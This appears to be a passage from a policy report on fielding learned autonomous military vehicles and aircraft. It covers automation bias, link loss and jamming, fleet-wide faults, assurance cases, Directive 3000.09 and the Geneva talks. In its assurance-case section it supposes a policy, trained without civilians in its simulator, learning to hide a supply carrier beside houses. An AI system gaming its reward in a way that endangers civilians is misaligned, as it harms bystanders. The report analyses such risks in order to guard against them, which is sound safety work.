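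The British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad for the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

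On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's identification equipment, its crews' poor awareness of the surrounding air traffic, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more human involvement and control.

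The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles, even a very accurate classifier could produce a dangerous share of false alerts. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alerts alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the alerts would point to friendly aircraft.

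The Tornado accident shows that a person's approval does not by itself make an engagement safe. The crew had a minute to decide, far longer than a dogfight supervisor gets, but they had little information of their own to question the machine with. Anyone who has to approve a shot needs a second source of identification and practice in rejecting wrong recommendations.

### Experiments on automation bias

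Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgement. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify enemies and civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell considerably. The participants were not soldiers and had little evidence to rely on once the images had disappeared, so the experiment probably overstates how readily a trained crew would defer to a machine. However, an operator who gets one short look at a target is in a similar position.

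Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly, while those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The participants were members of the public, so an army would have to test its own operators.

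### Losing the link, or losing it to an enemy

A vehicle out of contact cannot receive an order to stop, so one safeguard is permission that expires. The operator's station renews it every second, and the vehicle breaks off if no renewal arrives for a set time. If interference randomly destroyed half the messages, a vehicle with a 10-second limit would break off by mistake about twice an hour. A 20-second limit would reduce this to about once in 600 hours, but an aircraft flying at 250 m/s could travel 5 km after its operator lost control of it.

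Deliberate jamming lasts longer than random interference, so an expiry time also lets the enemy send the aircraft home by jamming it. It makes sense to set a different time for each function. Permission to fire could lapse immediately and permission to pursue after 20 seconds. The policy could keep permission to evade missiles throughout, because evasion is urgent and harms nobody if the aircraft stays within its boundary.

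An enemy who takes over the command channel can issue orders, which makes this worse than jamming. Encryption hides the messages. Authentication adds a code that only the operator's equipment can produce, and a counter lets the vehicle reject a genuine order that the enemy has recorded and sent again. None of this helps if the enemy captures the operator's equipment. A vehicle can reduce the damage by accepting radio orders that tighten its limits but rejecting any that extend them beyond those loaded before departure. The enemy could then send it home but could not give it a new area to attack.

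### One operator with many vehicles

A vehicle that only just met RACER's first-phase goals, 18 km/h with one intervention every 2 km, would drive for 6.7 minutes between interventions. If each intervention took two minutes, four vehicles sharing one operator would need 8 minutes of help in every 8.7, so they would often have to wait. In combat, their requests would also arrive together, because the same ambush affects all the vehicles.

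A commander should therefore assign each operator only as many vehicles as the operator can handle in the busiest few minutes, not under the average workload. Each vehicle also needs a safe way to wait, and must never treat a busy operator's silence as approval.

One unreliable aircraft can lower a person's trust in all the aircraft they are monitoring. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which 13 fighter pilots each monitored four uncrewed aircraft for errors. Experienced pilots could still tell the reliable aircraft from the unreliable ones. Showing a separate record for each vehicle should make this easier.

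### The same fault in every vehicle

A co-founder of Shield AI told The War Zone that fleet learning would put the best AI pilot on every aircraft. The same update would also copy that pilot's faults to the whole fleet. If each of 100 aircraft has a 1% chance of failing on a mission, the average loss is one aircraft, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of losing ten or more is about one in 13 million, but if they all come from one shared fault, there is a 1% chance of losing all 100.

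Developers can reduce the risk of a fault shared across the fleet by updating a few aircraft first and keeping the rest on the previous version. Using several different networks helps less than one might expect, since Go-playing programs with different types of network shared a weakness. A conventional backup controller is more clearly independent of the policy, but if every aircraft carries the same backup, a flaw in it could also affect them all. Commanders also need a way to turn off one function, such as pursuit, across the whole fleet without grounding the aircraft.

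### Fast escalation and gradual widening

Two opposing policies could escalate a confrontation before anyone understood what had started it. Suppose they take turns responding, one response every half second, and each response is 20% stronger than the action that provoked it. The twentieth response, after ten seconds, is 38 times as strong as the original action. People who took ten seconds to respond would have responded only once. The public trials on full-size fighters provide no evidence about this risk, because the agents faced people or simulated opponents.

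One safeguard bars a policy from responding with more force than it faces. Another makes it break off after a first encounter near a border and wait for a person to approve a second. Both give an opponent an advantage, so a commander may accept them on patrol but not in open war.

Delegation can also widen slowly. Javorsek describes how carmakers introduced automated features one at a time to build trust. That approach is sensible, but an aircraft allowed to evade missiles might later be allowed to turn towards the launcher, and later still to fire at it. Each change looks small, but only the last requires the software to identify a target. A written list of delegated functions, each with its own evidence and expiry date, makes such changes visible. Months of safe use should not extend the list automatically.

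Frank Kendall's flight in the X-62A shows how easily trust in an AI's flying can extend to its decisions about weapons. After about an hour aboard, the Air Force secretary said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, according to Copp. He had watched it manoeuvre against a known opponent, which is little evidence that it could identify one. Kendall also said that people would always oversee the use of weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned against "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software".

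### Is a tired crew safer?

People make fatal mistakes too. A pilot can black out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up, and a tank crew may be exhausted after days of poor sleep. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites dozens of mid-air collisions involving F-16s and F/A-18s in recent decades. Automatic ground collision avoidance has already saved pilots who could not recover the aircraft themselves.

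Machines can also be more precise. In 2017 flights of an earlier configuration of the X-62A, a system called Death Claw automated the last part of aiming the gun. Javorsek reports a substantial improvement and unanimously positive comments from pilots. Better aim could mean fewer stray rounds. Supporters of machine control also argue that an uncrewed vehicle can hold its fire until a target is certain because it has no crew to protect, and that fear and anger do not affect its decisions.

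The best of this evidence comes from tasks with a clear right answer, such as keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground. Whether a distant vehicle is hostile is less clear, because it can depend on who is inside and what they intend. Patriot's software misidentified friendly aircraft even though it could not get tired. A policy can also make errors of its own kind, as the fixed-wing drone's did when its clock ran past the values seen in training. Software also holds fire only if someone has designed it to.

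A fair comparison would also include a rested crew with automatic aids. Collision avoidance leaves tactical decisions to the pilot, so its record strongly supports automatic recovery but only weakly supports letting a policy choose whom to fight. People still bear the legal duties that come with that choice.

### What replaces the safety pilot

A test aircraft loses several protections when it flies without a pilot. According to Thurling and Landers, having a pilot aboard the X-62A means the aircraft needs no flight termination system to end the flight deliberately if control is lost. The pilot's presence also makes it simpler to work out where the aircraft might come down. An uncrewed aircraft needs a termination system and a more complex analysis of where it might come down, along with substitutes for the pilot's other jobs.

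| What the safety pilot does | Possible replacement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notices dangerous behaviour | On-board monitor and an operator watching the aircraft's data | Both may depend on the same faulty sensor |
| Disconnects the policy | Automatic switch and a remote command | The remote command needs a working link |
| Flies the aircraft afterwards | Conventional autopilot | It can fail too, as the YFQ-42A's did |
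| Looks out of the window | Separate sensors or ground radar | Ground radar may not cover enemy territory |
| Gets the aircraft home or chooses where to abandon it | Pre-planned routes and a flight termination system | The plan may not fit the emergency |

Flight termination works best over an empty range. Ignoring air resistance, an aircraft that loses power and lift at height h and speed v travels forward another

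x = v √(2h / g)

An aircraft whose flight is terminated at 10,000 feet and 250 m/s would travel about 6 km horizontally before hitting the ground, ignoring drag. Over a town, terminating the flight could do more harm than letting the backup controller continue. In combat, the termination system also gives the enemy another radio channel to attack, so a commander may prefer to do without it.

A pilot can notice that something is wrong without having been told what to look for, and no single device replaces that ability. Teams can measure how much they still depend on it by flying the complete uncrewed system with a safety pilot aboard, planting faults and asking the pilot to intervene only when the automatic protection fails. The limiter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A would suit this test. If the equipment handles 19 of 20 planted faults and the pilot has to handle the other,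 the team knows which failure would have led to the loss of an aircraft with no pilot aboard.

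## Deciding whether the system may be used

An official has to judge whether the test reports, simulator comparisons and monitor logs justify approving a particular vehicle for a particular task. An assurance case sets out the reasoning as a structured argument, with a main claim, smaller claims that together would make it true, and evidence for each smaller claim.

A well-organized safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fatal danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A useful precaution is to write next to each claim what would undermine it, and then have someone outside the project look for that evidence.

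### An assurance case for a supply carrier

A hypothetical two-tonne tracked vehicle, unarmed and with nobody on board, carries supplies along a 6 km corridor of farmland. Its tactical policy chooses the speed and path that best keep it out of sight of enemy scouting drones. A monitor stops the vehicle if it gets too close to a person, a steep slope or the edge of the corridor. Each vehicle has one operator.

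The top claim could be that the carrier endangers a person on fewer than one trip in 1,000 and delivers its load on at least nine trips in ten, at speeds up to 5 m/s on dry or wet ground without snow. A general claim that the carrier is safe would be impossible to test. "Endangers" also needs a definition, such as moving within two metres of a person.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
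|---|---|---|
| The simulator is accurate enough for this task | Command replay on the corridor's soils, loaded and empty, and paired real and simulated trips | A real failure that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| The policy can evade drones it has not met before | Trips with the final version against skilled drone pilots and attackers trained to beat it | A simple search pattern that finds the carrier every time |
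| The on-board limits stop dangerous commands | Braking tests on the most slippery permitted ground, and deliberately bad commands | A sensor fault that misleads both the policy and the monitor |
| Operators can do what the case expects of them | Trials with tired operators, planted faults and a poor radio link | A task that needs a faster reaction than the operators managed |
| Monitoring in service will show when the case no longer holds | Complete records from trial vehicles, and a named person who can suspend use | Lost vehicles that leave no records, or records that nobody reads |

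The claim about the policy also depends on its reward. If the simulator contains no civilians, the reward cannot penalize harm to them, and the policy may learn to hide the carrier next to houses, where an attack on it could kill the people inside. The carrier would then be unfit for use even if it passed every evasion test.

The claims can also fail together. Suppose the policy heads towards a person on one trip in 50, and the monitor fails to detect a person on one trip in 100. If these errors are independent, both happen on one trip in 5,000, well within the limit. Now suppose that all the monitor's errors and half the policy's happen on the 5% of trips with heavy dust. On those trips each fails a fifth of the time, and the chance of both failing on any given trip is at least

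0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002

That is one trip in 500, so the carrier fails to meet its target even though neither error rate has changed. An official should therefore ask for evidence that safeguards fail independently wherever one is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

Showing by trials alone that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trips without a failure. Five carriers each making ten trips a day would need 60 days, and nobody could retrain the policy during that time. This is feasible for a slow vehicle on a short route but far harder for a fighter.

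### What Directive 3000.09 covers

In the United States, the main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the carrier. It would apply if a gun were added, even if the policy that drives the vehicle stayed the same.

| Version of the carrier | Category under the directive | Senior review |
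|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Not covered | No |
| The gun fires only at targets an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The gun shoots down drones attacking the carrier while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised defence of a vehicle | No |
| The gun selects and attacks other vehicles by itself | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system may find targets, cue them to an operator and time the shot, as long as the operator selects the target. A fighter like the Gripen E in the Centaur flights would therefore be semi-autonomous if the pilot selects the target.

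The level of scrutiny therefore depends on who selects the target, and very little on how hard the driving or flying software is to verify. A learned policy needs no senior review if a person selects the target, even though the policy's approach to the target determines how long that person has to decide.

The senior review, where it applies, takes place before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that testing covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that someone will monitor the system for changes in its surroundings, data and use. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, but a test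 or exercise does not. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense.

The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon has to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which is a demanding standard for a policy trained against simulated opponents. If it can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it has to break off or get input from its operator. But the directive contains no failure rates. It requires "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". Someone in each programme has to turn these phrases into numbers, preferably before the test results are in.

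The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate requirements for testing and legal review, so those appear to remain in force. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

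### Retraining under the directive

A weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. This leaves a lot to interpretation for a learned policy, because retraining can replace all of a network's weights while keeping the same architecture, task and inputs. Engineers might disagree about whether that is a routine update or a new algorithm.

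The rules for retesting have a similar gap. After initial operational testing, further changes must be tested to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". New operating states need additional testing, and changes to how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. These rules suit software with distinct states, such as "patrol", "return" and "wait for operator". A retrained policy may keep the same states and transitions but attack head-on where the old one attacked from behind. Tests of the safety features would probably not detect the difference.

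The directive also requires tests showing that developers can quickly reprogram a system to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but each quick correction produces a policy that has been tested less than the one it replaces. A programme can make quick corrections and still use a well-tested policy only if it can repeat its tests almost as quickly as it can retrain.

### The revision ordered in 2026

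The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then a review every year. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check. Anyone handling a real application should first confirm which version is in force.

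The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. No company may be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor therefore could not send retrained weights to a fleet without that approval, even to fix a fault.

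Critics disagree about what the update should change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that assigns targets to other machines. Just Security sees no need for an overhaul but asks for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. This inconsistent use of terms is the more important problem for a tactical policy, since a single word can decide whether senior officials review the weapon.

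Congress may write parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would codify the review process, require records of how systems select targets, and create a repository for failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The repository would be especially useful for near misses, which programmes rarely publish.

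### Fewer independent testers

Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic testing, judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met them, and decides how much retesting a change needs. The office is outside the services that want to buy the weapons.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Liang reports that in 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds. But the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for testing autonomous weapons.

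The cuts halved the number of people who can question a service's test plan from outside, while learned software was making those plans harder to judge. Operational testing continues because the services still have their own test organisations. It is not known whether any particular weapon received a worse evaluation as a result. Officials who doubt that the office has enough time for their system can name another independent reviewer and give that person access to the raw logs and the right to record disagreement in the assurance case.

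### Airworthiness and standards for learned software

An aircraft also needs military airworthiness approval, which confirms that it can fly safely within stated limits. In the United States, each service certifies its own aircraft. Approval covers the structure, engine, flight controls and software, but not whether a manoeuvre makes tactical sense. Ground vehicles go through a separate safety process. The US Army, for instance, requires a safety release before soldiers use new equipment in a test.

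Military Standard 882E, which Directive 3000.09 cites, describes how to assess the danger. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. They also classify software by how much control it has and whether an independent mechanism has time to intervene. They analyze and test software more thoroughly when it has more control and could do more harm. The more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

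Ordinary aircraft software standards fit a learned policy poorly. Developers are expected to trace code back to written requirements, but they can't trace the value of any one of 243,000 weights to a requirement. Civil aviation bodies have been working on alternatives.

| Document | Status | Use for a policy trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Published in 2017 and revised in 2021 | Describes how a monitor and backup can limit any complex function |
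| SAE ARP6983 | Still a draft in 2025 | Covers the development of learned software, concentrating on supervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published in 2024 as guidance | Covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning for later |

EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator, also proposed formal rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. These documents bind a military authority only if it chooses to adopt them.

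A supervised-learning network learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers, so an assessor can check whether the examples represent the conditions of use. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own examples by acting in a simulator, so an assessor has to examine the simulator, the reward and the opponents. The supervised-learning guidance gives little help with any of these. F3269 avoids the problem by relying mostly on the monitor, which makes it the most usable of the three for now, though it does not cover tactics.

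### Legal review and the talks in Geneva

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Department of Defense policy also requires legal reviews, including when a service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

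Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings. A lawyer reviewing a conventional shell can rely on its known blast and accuracy. With a learned policy, the lawyer depends on the test team to explain what the weapon will do, and a review of one version may not apply to the next. It would help to state in the review which version it covers and which behaviour it assumes, so that engineers know when to ask for a new review.

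The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A company that also sells the same navigation software to farmers may have to comply with the Act for the civilian version.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though states have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and their military policies use different standards for human involvement. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO policy to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how much time a person needs to exercise that oversight or judgment.

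The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Midway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

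Experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether these should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, though the largest military powers might not join. Until then, an official has to rely on national rules and the general law of war.

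### Field early, wait, or prohibit

Supporters of early fielding argue that waiting also carries risks. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. Some evidence does exist only in war, since no test range can reproduce an enemy's newest jamming or the tactics it will invent once it meets the vehicle.

US policy has moved in this direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the June memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes deadlines issued on 2 December for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

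The evidence about Russia is not clear enough to support the argument for early fielding. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS also stops short of recommending early fielding, and instead recommends that experiments start in US training and exercises, with systematic evaluation. Both sides learn once the system is in service. The enemy learns from every encounter it survives, but when a vehicle is lost, its records are lost too. Early use makes most sense where a failure would lose only the vehicle, as with a supply carrier in an empty corridor.

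People who would hold a system back until it meets a set standard worry that a commander who has already planned an operation around a vehicle may feel pressure to accept almost any test result. Setting the standard beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away. It also gives developers a reason to collect evidence they might otherwise skip.

However, a strict standard can lead to more deaths. Suppose crewed trucks supply the same position, and a soldier dies on one trip in 200. If the trucks make 3,000 trips while the carrier completes the 3,000 needed to demonstrate its target, about 15 soldiers die. Showing only that the carrier is less dangerous than the trucks would take about 600 trips without a death. That comparison is usually the better starting point, but it has to account for who is at risk. A lower total number of deaths does not make a carrier acceptable if it saves soldiers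 by endangering farmers in the corridor.

Some people would prohibit delegating certain decisions to a machine, however well it performs in tests. They argue that tests can measure how often it attacks the wrong person, but that even when the error rate is low, no person has made the decision and can answer for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Even strong supporters of military autonomy accept some absolute limits. In its draft, the Senate committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology but would forbid using it for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

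Opponents reply that a required human decision can be a formality, as it nearly was for the Patriot crew that had been taught to trust its system. Missile defences sometimes have to act faster than people can. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a weapon that needs approval to fire into one that does not. These are good reasons to define a prohibition carefully, but they do not refute the argument about responsibility. If a person must make the decision and their approval has become a formality, they need more time and better information.

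The three positions conflict less when each is applied to a different function. An army could start using an unarmed carrier early, set a strict standard for an aircraft that flies near crewed ones, and forbid any policy from choosing people as targets. Such a ban would still allow most of the tactical policies in public trials, since they control manoeuvres.

### Approving a first use

A first approval should be narrow enough to check. For the carrier, it could cover five vehicles, one corridor and 60 days, with a recovery team nearby and no travel while people are working in the fields. The approval should identify the policy by its checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file of weights and changes if any weight changes. The vehicle can recalculate the checksum each time it starts and run the file only if the result matches the approved one.

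Each vehicle should record what the policy received, what it commanded, what the monitor changed and what the operator did. If the records are copied after every trip, losing the vehicle destroys only the records from its last trip. Someone also has to compare the records with the test results, because conditions can move outside the approved range without causing an accident. This might happen during an unusually wet month, or when the enemy starts using a new type of drone.

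The approval should state in advance which events will end it. Some events should stop all the vehicles immediately, such as contact with a person or a dangerous command that gets past the monitor. Others, such as interventions by the monitor, need a threshold. If the monitor intervened on 2% of trips in testing, the chance of it intervening on six or more of the first 100 trips would be only about 1.5% if the rate had not changed. Six would therefore be a good reason to suspend use and investigate, even if every load arrived. Whoever can suspend use should not depend on the programme's success.

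When developers retrain the policy, the old approval should not carry over by default. They can first run the new version in shadow mode, where it receives live data and they record its commands while the old version keeps control. This reveals crashes, missing inputs and large disagreements between the versions without the risk of giving the new one control. But because its commands are not carried out, shadow mode doesn't test how the new version handles the results of its own choices, so developers still need to repeat the simulated and real tests. If the new policy places greater demands on the monitor, the monitor may need new tests too.

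The official can approve the new version for only one or two carriers at first. If it performs worse than the old one, the unit can switch those carriers back to an earlier version, as long as that version's approval is still valid and someone has kept the file.
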